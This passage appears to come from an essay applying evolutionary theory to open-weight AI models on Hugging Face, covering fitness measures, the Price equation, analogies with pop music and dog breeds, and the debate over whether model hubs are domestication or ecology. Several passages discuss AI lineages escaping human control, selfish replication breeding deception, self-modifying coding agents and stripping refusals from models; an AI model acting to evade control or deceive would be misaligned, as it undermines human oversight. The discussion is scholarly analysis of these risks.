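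Likes require a logged-in user to click a button, so nobody inflates them by accident, but they measure something different from downloads. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked 66,909 Hugging Face models by downloads and by likes. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Quantized (compressed) models made up 31.1 per cent of the less-liked group and 14.7 per cent of the most-liked group, while the difference by downloads was negligible. Perhaps people download the compressed copy but like the original. Likes are also scarce. Of roughly 967,000 models that were at least six months old and above a minimum file size, fewer than 7 per cent had at least two likes.

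The number of derivatives is closest to what Lewontin meant by reproduction, but counting them depends on parent tags, which many models lack. Missing tags do little harm if they are missing at random. But if people who strip out a model's refusals tend not to name the parent, the count will be too low for whichever parents those people prefer. Spam inflates the count. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but a burst of spam in June 2024 still distorted that month's figures.

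One could also count descendants after two or three generations. This would separate models whose children have children of their own from models whose children have none, the distinction behind Lewontin's stricter 1970 condition. But the count favours older models. A model from 2023 has had three years to gain great-grandchildren, so a fair comparison has to give every model the same amount of time. The count also misses descendants whenever a developer does not record a model's parent.

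Nobody publishes a count of running copies. The nearest substitute comes from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models and reports how much text each one processes. Meta's Llama models had 37.4 per cent of the open-model traffic there in January 2025. A year later, none was among the ten most used models, the only ones OpenRouter reported. Yet in February 2026 about 11 per cent of new derivatives were still built on Meta's models. The Llama family therefore looked nearly extinct when measured by traffic, though it was still among the families with the most new derivatives on the hub. Lambert and Brand find that the measures agree on broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a source on the grounds that its users and its selection of models are too unrepresentative.

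The best main measure of fitness for a test of selection is the number of derivatives other than quantizations, counted over the same period for each parent model. These derivatives can pass on altered traits, but downloads can't. The number of running copies would be more useful for estimating how many people a harmful trait reaches.

### Fitness as an expected value

If a model's fitness means the number of derivatives it has left, then "the fittest models spread the most" is true by definition, even if developers chose which models to build on by rolling dice. Biologists avoid this problem by treating fitness as an expected value, the average number of offspring that individuals with certain traits would leave in a certain environment if the same situation played out many times. Any one individual may leave many more or many fewer.

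Suppose somebody uploads the same model file twice under different names. One copy happens to feature in a popular video and gets 300 derivatives, while the other gets four. The weights are identical, so they can't explain the gap, and if fitness depends on traits in the weights, both copies are equally fit. Defining fitness this way also makes claims about it possible to disprove. For example, "Models that refuse less are fitter on this hub" is false if those models leave no more derivatives, on average, than similar models that refuse more.

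The uploader's reputation may help a model a great deal, but a hobbyist who fine-tunes a famous company's model gets its weights and not the company's reputation. It therefore makes more sense to treat reputation as part of the environment than as a heritable trait.

Even the average number of offspring can mislead if a whole lineage can fail at once. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a simple model in which each individual takes one of two actions, and only one of the actions allows reproduction in each generation. If the first action works 60 per cent of the time and each successful individual has ten offspring, a lineage whose members all take that action can expect six offspring per member, while a lineage that splits 60 to 40 can expect only 5.2. But the first lineage dies out the first time the other action works, so the second does better in the long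 run. Lo and Zhao therefore judge a lineage by the average logarithm of its growth, which heavily penalises generations with growth close to zero. A family of models that all need the same software could fail in a similar way if the software's maintainers abandoned it.

### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price worked out a general way to separate selection from other change in the early 1970s. For a population of parents and their offspring,

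$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $z$ is a parent's value for some trait, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses, and $\bar{z}$ is the average over all parents.
- $w$ is the number of offspring a parent leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is the average number.
- $\Delta z$ is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value.
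- $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the average of all the offspring minus the average of all the parents. This is the total change that needs explaining.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance between offspring number and trait. It is positive if parents with high values leave more offspring and negative if they leave fewer.
- $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average of $w$ times $\Delta z$ over all parents, so a parent with many offspring counts for more.

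The covariance is the selection term, and the last part is the transmission term. Dividing both by $\bar{w}$ gives their contributions to the change in the average.

Suppose four models refuse 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of a set of requests, and the stricter ones have fewer derivatives. Suppose also that each derivative's refusal rate is 10 percentage points lower than its parent's.

| Parent refuses ($z$) | Derivatives ($w$) | Each derivative refuses | $w \times z$ | $w \times \Delta z$ |
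|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 60 | −10 |
| 40% | 2 | 30% | 80 | −20 |
| 20% | 5 | 10% | 100 | −50 |
| **Average: 50%** | **2** | **20%** | **60** | **−20** |

The covariance is the average of $w \times z$ minus the product of the two averages, or 60 − 2 × 50 = −40. The transmission term is −20, so the sum is −60. Dividing that by two, the average number of derivatives per parent, gives a fall of 30 percentage points, from 50 to 20 per cent. Selection accounts for 20 of those points and directed change for 10.

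The same fall could happen without selection, so the two averages alone cannot show how much of it selection caused. If each of the four models had two derivatives, and every derivative refused only 40 per cent as often as its parent, the derivatives would again average 20 per cent. The covariance would be zero, because strict and permissive parents had the same number of derivatives. Selection would instead explain all 30 points if every derivative descended from the most permissive model and refused exactly as often as it did.

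A consistent direction of change is not by itself evidence of selection. In the worked example, every derivative moves in the same direction by the same amount, but this change belongs entirely to the transmission term and would remain if all four parents had equal numbers of derivatives. The consistent changes in licences, tasks and languages that Laufer and colleagues attribute to "environmental pressures" are of the same kind, because they are differences between parents and their own children. The pressures may well be real. A developer who drops twelve languages and keeps English may be responding to customers, but that is one developer's decision and doesn't require any multilingual competitor to fail.

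The equation also assumes that generations don't overlap, but on hubs parents stay online, so the later population includes them as well as their children. One option is to count each surviving parent as an unchanged offspring of itself. In the example, the average would then fall only to 30 per cent, and selection would account for two thirds of the fall. A merged model with two parents can count as half an offspring of each.

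New base models are harder to account for. If a company uploaded one that refused 80 per cent of requests, the average refusal rate across that model and the eight derivatives would be about 27 per cent instead of 20. Neither term covers this rise, because the new model has no recorded parent. If a few companies determine most of what happens on the hub, much of their influence will come through new base models, and an analysis of parents and children alone would miss it.

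### Learning and search as rivals to selection

Lo and Zhao's model shows how quickly directed change can overtake selection. It compares three kinds of evolution. In the Darwinian kind, behaviour passes unchanged from parent to offspring, so a population can improve only if its better lineages outgrow the others. In the Lamarckian kind, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In the agent-directed kind, individuals also try out variants of themselves, keep the best one and then learn from there. An AI system that evolves this way can decide how many variants to try.

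The comparison begins just after the environment has changed. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that now works best, and the rest behave in the way that used to work best. The population so grows more slowly than it could, and Lo and Zhao measure how many generations it takes to eliminate 99 per cent of that shortfall. Across 200,000 simulated runs, Darwinian evolution took about 145 generations on average. Lamarckian evolution took 22 when learning closed a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2, with only one variant per generation. Each variant could close up to half of the gap.

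The reason is visible in a formula that resembles the Price equation. If $q$ is the share of the well-adapted lineage, $f$ the behaviour of the other lineage and $p$ the best behaviour, then the population's average behaviour misses the best by

$$(1-q)(f-p)$$

Selection shrinks the first factor by raising $q$, while learning and search shrink the second by bringing $f$ closer to $p$. In Darwinian evolution, a very rare lineage must first have time to become common. Learning doesn't require this and works even if no member of the population behaves well at the start.

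Learning also weakens selection. As the badly adapted lineage improves, the other lineage loses its advantage, until the two grow at nearly the same rate. On a hub, if developers could see what users want and quickly train for it, users would have less to choose between. The covariance between the trait and the number of derivatives could then be small even if users were very choosy, so a small selection term shows only that selection had little effect over the period.

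The speeds come from a mathematical model, not from data on real AI systems, and they depend on the numbers chosen for the model. With the same environment, learning must close at least about 8 per cent of the gap per generation to beat Darwinian evolution in the long run. The main comparison also assumes that learning and search move in the right direction.

Lo and Zhao then drop that assumption and give the evaluator the wrong target. The agent steadily improves by the evaluator's standard but settles on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection still favours the lineage that behaves correctly, because it depends on actual reproduction, but the correction can be very slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. In the simulated environment, the best probability of taking the first action rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If the evaluator's target were 0.55,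 the correct lineage's growth advantage over a lineage at 0.55 would be about a sixteenth of its advantage over one still at 0.40. A developer who trains for a slightly faulty benchmark may likewise mislead users for a long time before users' choices correct the error.

Directed change can include selection that the hub doesn't record. A developer may train twenty versions of a model, test them all, and upload the best. This is selection among twenty candidates, and it closely resembles the search step in agent-directed evolution, with a person doing the choosing. The hub records only one parent and one improved child, so the whole improvement falls under the transmission term. Whether a change counts as selection or transmission therefore depends on which population one is studying. In a study of selection by the hub's users, the improvement belongs in the transmission term because the users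 never saw the other nineteen versions.

### How luck gets into the selection term

The Price equation uses the number of offspring that parents actually left, and it is exact whatever the reason for that number. If permissive models happen to have more derivatives by chance, the covariance is as large as if developers had sought them out. In the worked example, offspring numbers rise steadily as refusal falls, but four models are too few to rule out luck. If the same four offspring numbers were assigned to the models at random, they would rise or fall steadily with refusal in 2 of the 24 possible assignments.

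Even on a hub with two million models, most derivatives come from a few families. In Lambert and Brand's data, 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every trait that Qwen models share, including any habit that users have never noticed, is therefore associated with high fitness. The thousands of derivatives provide closer to one independent piece of evidence about which trait mattered than thousands.

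If we could run the hub's history several times, we could see whether the same models win each time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this for pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, known as the Music Lab experiment. They built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site assigned some participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

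The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. In the worlds with visible counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the winners differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere. Watts later cited a song that ranked 26th of the 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

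A song's average success across the eight worlds approximates fitness as an expected value, and the spread around that average shows how much was luck. Hugging Face displays download counts and lets users sort by them, much as in the second experiment, but its history has happened only once, so nobody can check how Qwen would have done in another run. Little is at stake in choosing a song and taste is hard to dispute, while a developer can run two models on the same task and compare the results. Quality should therefore count for more on Hugging Face, at least among developers who test models.

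### Popular dogs

Dog breeds have a longer record, and people clearly control their reproduction. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, tested whether random copying could explain which breeds Americans own. In such a model, each new owner copies the breed of a randomly chosen earlier owner, and occasionally someone introduces a new breed. No breed is better than any other, but some still become very common because a breed with more owners is more likely to be copied. Biologists call the same effect in genes neutral drift.

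The model fitted the distribution of popularity among breeds in each of the previous 50 years, but it failed for certain breeds whose popularity changed very sharply. After Disney's *101 Dalmatians* returned to cinemas in 1985, annual Dalmatian registrations rose from 6,880 to 42,816 in 1993, then fell to 4,652 within six years, according to the paper's figures as quoted by National Purebred Dog Day, a website about pedigree dogs. *Forty-two thousand and one Dalmatians* (Herzog, 2006) found nine breeds with especially marked booms and busts among 48.6 million puppy registrations from 1946 to 2003. Their booms lasted 14 years on average, and annual registrations grew by 3,200 per cent before falling just as steeply.

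A good fit to random copying doesn't prove that people copied at random, because other processes can produce the same distributions, as shown in later work described in the review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*. Popularity can also rise or fall for years at a time, as *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity* points out, whereas random copying generally predicts no connection between one year's change and the next. Random copying is most useful as a baseline. If the popularity of AI models matched what it predicts, their unequal success would not be evidence that users had selected anything.

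Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007) predicted that, under random copying, turnover in a list of the most popular variants depends on the list's length and the rate of innovation, but not on population size. They report that American charts of music, first names and dog breeds fit this prediction. If users of a hub copy one another's choices at random, the top hundred models should change no faster after the number of users doubles, provided the rate of innovation stays the same.

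None of this evidence covers the dogs' own traits. *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues, 2013) combines American Kennel Club registrations from 1926 to 2005, covering over 50 million dogs of about 150 breeds, with a questionnaire that scores dogs' behaviour on 14 scales, such as trainability, aggression towards the owner and fear of strangers. Both kinds of data were available for 80 breeds and 8,645 dogs. The researchers compared each scale with a breed's total registrations, how much these varied from year to year, how fast they rose before their peak, and how fast they fell after it.

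Breeds differed on all 14 scales, so owners could have chosen between them on that basis. Yet only 2 of the 56 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5 per cent level, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. Longevity made no difference either. The one clear association was that breeds with more inherited disorders were more popular, the opposite of what careful buyers would produce. Breeds with many disorders lost some popularity during the last decade of the record, but the number of disorders explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how popularity changed. Ghirlanda and colleagues conclude that fashion mattered more than function.

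The study can't rule out weak effects, because with only 80 breeds it would usually miss a correlation weaker than about 0.2. The behaviour scores came from recent dogs, but the results were the same using only registrations from 1996 to 2005. More importantly, the researchers tested temperament and health but not looks, so they could have missed strong selection if people choose dogs for their coats and faces. The link with disorders doesn't necessarily mean that disorders help a breed spread. It could also come from heavy breeding from a few champions, or from vets paying more attention to common breeds.

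Selection can also be strong at one level and nearly absent at another, as it can be in dogs. A breeder of Dalmatians chooses parents carefully for their spots, while the number of people who want a Dalmatian may depend on a film. Similarly, a hobbyist on the hub might choose Qwen because everyone else uses it, then carefully compare a dozen Qwen derivatives before deciding which to build on. Calculating the covariance across all derivatives on the hub would mix the effects of fashion among families with those of selection within them, so it is better to calculate it within each family as well.

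### Which traits go with popularity on the hub?

Wu and colleagues carried out the closest thing to the dog study for AI models. They recorded 31 features of each of their 66,909 models and compared the most popular 10 per cent with the least popular 80 per cent. The clearest difference was in documentation. Popular models had longer model cards, with more code examples and more links to papers. When models were ranked by downloads, the median card length was 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. Most other differences were tiny.

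A statistical model that combined the features predicted popularity much better than any single feature. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it rated the popular one higher about 86 per cent of the time for downloads and 85 per cent for likes. It was less good at identifying the most popular models, finding 44 per cent of the top group by downloads and 23 per cent by likes. Popularity on the hub is therefore partly predictable, which is hard to reconcile with copying that happens regardless of a model's features.

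But prediction doesn't establish selection on heritable traits. A model doesn't inherit a long model card through its parent's weights. The features include file size and quantization, but nothing about how a model behaves, such as its accuracy, how often it refuses or whether it flatters its users. Popularity could also lead to longer documentation, if developers write more once a model has attracted users with questions. And the study counted downloads and likes, not derivatives.

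Reputation is the most serious gap. A well-known company has the resources to write a thorough model card, and people will try its model whatever the card contains. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for a contributor's reputation beyond broad labels such as "company" or "university", which they used only to split the models into groups. Predictors trained on one group did considerably worse on another, and the drop was larger when the groups differed by type of uploader than when they differed by type of task. The features of a successful model therefore depend on who uploads it, but this doesn't show how much the uploader's name itself contributes to success.

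Performance is a better candidate for a trait that users select. Lambert and Brand followed the scores of open models on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The best Chinese model overtook the best American one in December 2024, and Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads about seven months later. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people tend to pick the best model available. The order of events fits that explanation, but this is a single event involving two countries, and Alibaba was also releasing many small models, which attract the most downloads.

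When models are compared with others of similar size, the differences in downloads are harder to explain by quality alone. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, both from Chinese developers, had fewer than expected. The OpenAI and Nvidia names may have helped, as may the models' licences, the hardware they need or the software that supports them.

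No published study seems to separate the effect of a model's traits on its adoption from the effect of its uploader's reputation. Comparing models from the same uploader would be a start, since they share a name. The comparison would still have to allow for publicity, because a company usually promotes the model it thinks is best.

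## Are thousands of hobbyists breeders or an environment?

If researchers showed that some open models leave more derivatives because of their traits, and not because of luck or a famous uploader, that would be selection in Lewontin's broad sense, but it wouldn't settle whether it was breeding or natural selection. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI is domesticated because people control its reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that this control may erode as AI systems begin to evolve in open environments, and they regard open-weight models as a step in that direction. Model hubs are awkward for both views because people make nearly every choice on a hub, but nobody is in charge of the overall result.

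### Darwinian by degrees

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith argued that Lewontin's yes-or-no conditions for natural selection hide large differences between populations, because some meet them fully and others only just. He proposed placing populations in a "Darwinian space", a graph whose axes are features that make natural selection work well. Paradigm cases, which any biologist would recognise, are in one corner, and marginal cases are further from it.

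Boudry and Friederich adopt this framework. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the more intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process, the less Darwinian it becomes, and the less reason we have to expect the selfishness common in wild animals. They don't discuss model hubs, but we can place hub models on each of their dimensions.

**Fidelity and variation.** Fidelity is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains that when fidelity is very low, useful changes disappear faster than they build up. Boudry and Friederich note that DNA in complex cells generally picks up no more than one mutation for every ten billion base pairs copied. A copied model file normally has no errors, and Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases because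 the viruses reproduce without variation. On a hub, though, people supply plenty of variation by fine-tuning and merging models. Fidelity then depends on how much of the parent survives fine-tuning. A good deal of its general ability seems to survive, but how much of its conduct does, such as refusal, is unknown.

In most animals, only eggs and sperm pass anything on, so changes to the rest of the body are not inherited. Models lack this reproductive specialization, and a derivative can inherit any weight that training has altered. This puts them close to slime moulds, which Boudry and Friederich list as a marginal case because they have neither specialized reproductive cells nor clear generations.

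On a smooth fitness landscape, small changes in a trait make small differences to reproductive success, so a population can improve step by step. On a rugged one, small changes cause large, unpredictable jumps in reproductive success, and populations get stuck. A lightly fine-tuned model usually behaves much like its parent, which suggests a fairly smooth landscape. But a slightly higher score can put a model at the top of a ranking and bring it far more attention than the runner-up gets. This makes the landscape steep in places, though models can still improve gradually on a steep slope. The landscape for hub models is probably somewhere between smooth and rugged.

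Natural selection works best when success depends on an individual's intrinsic features, such as its chemical composition, rather than on its relations to others, such as being somebody's cousin. When success depends mostly on outside circumstances, the result is drift. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* cites Godfrey-Smith's view that Darwinian models fit culture less well as power among people becomes more unequal. A tune may spread because its record company can pay for advertising, whatever its musical merits. Alibaba and OpenAI have a similar advantage over a hobbyist, so the success of Hub models probably depends less on intrinsic features than that of most wild animals, though how much less is unknown.

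Godfrey-Smith also considers competition, meaning how much one individual's reproduction reduces another's, and *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations (2022)* defends it as a core feature of paradigm cases. Models on a hub compete for developers' time and computing power. Somebody who spends a week fine-tuning Qwen usually isn't fine-tuning Llama that week. The competition is milder than among animals, because an unpopular model's page can stay online indefinitely.

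**Horizontal transmission.** In paradigm cases, traits pass only from a few parents to their offspring, and the branches of the family tree never rejoin. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ, especially where companies publish their work openly. Merging models is the clearest example. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes a merged model that improved in Japanese and kept its strong English. Recorded merges are rare on hubs, but shared training data can also carry traits from one family to another, so hub models differ considerably from paradigm cases in this respect.

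Paradigm cases of evolution proceed mostly by small variations, while engineers can replace a whole design at once. Model hubs show both kinds of change. Most derivatives are modest changes to existing weights, but a base model trained from scratch is a large jump with no recorded parent.

Boudry and Friederich consider directedness the most important dimension. People can direct the variation, the selection or both. A developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions directs the variation, while one who tries a dozen medical models and builds on the best directs the selection. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more, because intelligent selectors determine what spreads even if the variants arise at random. Hub users do both, one model at a time, and the dispute is over whether thousands of such choices amount to a directed process.

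Hub models are a mixed case. They have abundant variation and at least moderate fidelity, but tangled ancestry, no division between reproductive and other parts, and a lot of human direction. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* sensibly judges such cases by whether the Darwinian comparison is useful, because one can always define "Darwinian" widely enough to include cultural change.

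A Darwinian explanation can be useful even when people direct the process. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* sets out Godfrey-Smith's view that inheritance becomes less Darwinian the more it depends on individuals' intelligence, but that selection can still help to explain complex traits. When a useful variant becomes common, more people can discover the next improvement to it. This seems true of a popular base model. With thousands of developers working on Qwen, somebody may find an improvement that a handful of users would have missed.

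A marginal case of natural selection can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. But *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) compares sharing AI code to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different bacteria. These bacteria are further than mice from the paradigm case of natural selection, and the gene transfer makes them harder to control. The safety part of Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore depends almost entirely on directedness.

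### The case for domestication

Biologists' most common test of whether an animal is domesticated is who controls its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich use it too. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because the great majority choose their own mates. AI systems meet it more easily, because people decided which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

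Control over reproduction changes which traits selection favors. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expect developers likewise to weed out AI systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could develop lethal AI systems while fully controlling their reproduction.

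Airline safety is a counterexample to Hendrycks's argument that competition takes the choice out of people's hands. Competition favours recklessness only if customers, regulators and courts allow it to be profitable. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators require it and a disaster can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and led to legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

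The comparison is less reassuring for a hub. A hobbyist who uploads a faulty adapter under a pseudonym has no ticket sales to lose and probably won't be sued. The main check is that other users may notice the fault and choose something else. That may work well enough for a model that writes bad code, but less well for one whose faults take months to appear or harm someone other than the user.

### The case for ecology

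Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, which people control, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes, much as Boudry and Friederich do. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses several of their examples. Genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s, belong to the breeder scenario. A program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, makes variants of the best and repeats. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models (2026)* applies a related method to populations of up to 40 language models. Tierra belongs to the ecosystem scenario. In this simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for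 memory and processing time. Nobody sets a goal for them, and parasites evolve, followed by parasites of the parasites.

An experimenter who runs a genetic algorithm applies one scoring rule to the whole population, while programs in Tierra copy themselves. Model hubs fall between the two because people make the copies, but each person applies a different rule.

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that this arrangement "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." They object that the domestication argument largely assumes centralized control, whereas open weights are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all shape fitness.

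This view has considerable merit. A farmer who disapproves of a cow's offspring can usually stop them from breeding, but a company that uploads its weights gives up that power. Another passage that Boudry quotes describes selection at several stages of a model's life. A company may select for docility, then platforms may select for whatever holds attention, and adversaries may select for usefulness in attacks. Something similar happens on hubs, where the standards of the company that bred the original model don't bind later developers. A developer can strip the refusals out of a cautious model, and other people then build on the altered version.

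To an individual developer, other users also behave much like an environment. A hobbyist can't negotiate with the thousands of people who might download a model, and can only observe what spreads and adapt to it, as a farmer adapts to the weather.

Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with farm animals because people will probably select AI for different traits. According to a figure reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control how those species reproduced. Breeding cows for milk, for example, didn't make them better at opening gates. The figure contrasts this with AI, which people will probably select for cognitive capacity, and that may erode their ability to control its reproduction.

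Boudry replies that chess programs have surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. This is a good counterexample to the idea that any increase in ability brings a desire to escape, but it is weaker evidence about general ability, because skill at chess is of no use outside chess. The objection itself applies only weakly to present hubs, where a person usually has to copy even a very capable model for it to spread.

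### Boudry's answer

Boudry denies that many selectors with different tastes amount to blind selection. He calls the situation a "decentralized multi-breeder scenario" and says it was the norm for most of the history of domestication. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds through countless decisions, without a central programme, and many of them had no plan to change the breed. Boudry cites no historical study for this, but it matches Darwin's account of unconscious selection.

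Boudry gives the same answer about people with bad intentions. If somebody selects a model because it keeps people hooked, that person is breeding it for a trait they value. The result may do harm, but he attributes the harm to a human aim such as profit, as he does with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

He also argues that dispersed breeding should make it less likely that all AI systems end up alike. Dog breeders wanted different things, so they produced very different dogs. If thousands of developers want different things from their models, a single type, selfish or not, should be less likely to take over.

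Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond to a condensed version of his arguments and don't return to the question of many selectors. They argue instead that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning what they visibly do, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

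This defends the word "domestication" but weakens the reassurance it was meant to provide. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous during breeding. People controlled the plants' reproduction throughout and weren't selecting for poison. If hub users are breeders in the same sense, the traits they select for will tend to improve, but they may also get traits they didn't select for.

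### What "control" can mean

Much of the disagreement depends on what "control" means. It can mean that each person chooses which model to copy, that somebody can stop a lineage, or that somebody intends the overall result. A farmer with a fenced herd has all three kinds of control, so they rarely need to be distinguished, but on a model hub one kind can exist without the others.

**Individual choice** is the power that people on hubs most clearly have. Someone decides to make a derivative and picks its parent. This is the main difference between a hub and Tierra, where a program can leave descendants without anyone wanting it to.

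Even so, hobbyists deliberately select only for the traits they notice. A hobbyist who picks a model for its prose style also gets its refusal habits, its gaps in knowledge and everything else in the weights. Automation leaves even less to human choice. If a developer sets up a program to merge models, test them and merge the best again, the developer chooses the test but leaves the program to select the parents of each new model.

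Boudry considers a case like this, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues see such techniques as "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so the agents are still under domestication. People do set the criterion, but if nobody examines the individual agents, traits that the tests don't measure can accumulate without anyone's approval.

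**The power to stop a lineage** is much weaker on a hub than in dog breeding, where a breeder can neuter a dog. An uploader can delete a model's page, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can still run it, fine-tune it or upload it elsewhere. Early removal may prevent a model from spreading, but once many people have the weights, removal mainly makes them harder to find.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They would require developers of high-impact AI agents to keep lineage records, including adapters and merges, and to make variants "signed and revocable". Revoking a model requires something that checks whether it still has permission to run, and an ordinary file of weights on a private computer has no such check. According to the HUN-REN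 Centre's statement, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete", which a company gives up by publishing its weights.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been downloaded, but this doesn't prove that hubs are ecosystems, because traditional breeders lacked the same power. A medieval farmer who gave seed to the next village couldn't take it back once the neighbours had sown it, even if it turned out badly. Those crops were still domesticated, so Boudry's comparison can also hold for weights that can't be recalled.

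An abandoned AI model can outlast an abandoned plant variety or animal breed. Stored seed eventually fails to germinate, and a dog breed disappears if nobody keeps breeding it, but a single copy of a model on an old disk could restart a lineage years after everyone else had given it up. Users can halt a model's spread by ignoring it, but only if practically all of them do so, because one person is enough to keep a lineage going. If 999 developers out of 1,000 reject a model because of some harmful trait, the remaining developer can still make derivatives and offer them to newcomers who have never heard of the problem.

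Nobody plans the population of models as a whole. Companies plan their base models, hobbyists plan their derivatives, and the people who run the hub decide how its search page works, but nobody decides what proportion of models should refuse a dangerous request or speak Portuguese.

Boudry and Friederich aren't entirely consistent about whether domestication requires an overall plan. Their main test is control over reproduction, which a crowd can have. But they also write that, for AI to stay domesticated, decisions about which systems to copy and which to discard must follow "some overarching principles of planning". Hubs can pass the main test, but they have no such plan. Boudry's later answer about many breeders works only if control over reproduction is enough, since he says nobody planned medieval crops or dogs as a whole.

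A farmer who plans a herd can say what it should look like in ten years. No overall intention guides a hub, so predicting it requires finding out what many people want and how their choices combine, and the result may be something none of them wanted. For example, derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents, which can happen without any developer wanting a hub that serves fewer languages. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can produce outcomes that nobody involved intended.

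Müller and colleagues are right that someone who wants to know where a hub is heading should count what spreads, as an ecologist would, and not just read developers' plans. Boudry better explains why a trait spreads, at least when users can see it, because the spread can usually be traced to somebody's preference. "Dispersed breeding" describes present hubs better than "ecology" does, provided the phrase isn't taken to imply that anyone can stop the process.

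### When the selectors share a yardstick

Boudry's argument about variety works only if the breeders' tastes are reasonably independent. A small calculation shows why. Suppose 10,000 developers choose which models to build on, and each has a mild preference either for long answers, scored +1, or for short ones, scored −1. If these preferences are as random as coin tosses, they nearly cancel out. The average will typically be about

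$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.01$$

in one direction or the other. Now suppose that 1,000 of the developers stop following their own taste and pick whatever leads a popular ranking, and that the ranking happens to favour long answers. Those 1,000 all count as +1, so the average rises to about 0.10, ten times the typical value without the ranking. Nine tenths of the developers are as varied as before, but the tenth who share a yardstick now determine the direction in which the population moves.

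Even if longer answers are more popular, developers who like short ones can go on breeding models that give them. The population may then split into two types, as dogs have split into terriers and greyhounds. Keeping lineages separate protects this variety. Developers tend to reduce it when they merge models or routinely start new projects from whichever model currently ranks highest.

Breeders with different goals can also converge because they need the same means. *AI Agents and Agentic AI in plant breeding* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI agent works on a crop's yield and another on its disease resistance. Both could choose a crossing plan that narrows the crop's genetic diversity, though neither was told to do so and neither considers the long-term harm. Similarly, a developer who wants a poet and one who wants a programmer may both start from Qwen because it is good at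 both jobs. Although their tastes differ as much as Boudry's argument requires, their models share a parent and any faults inherited from it.

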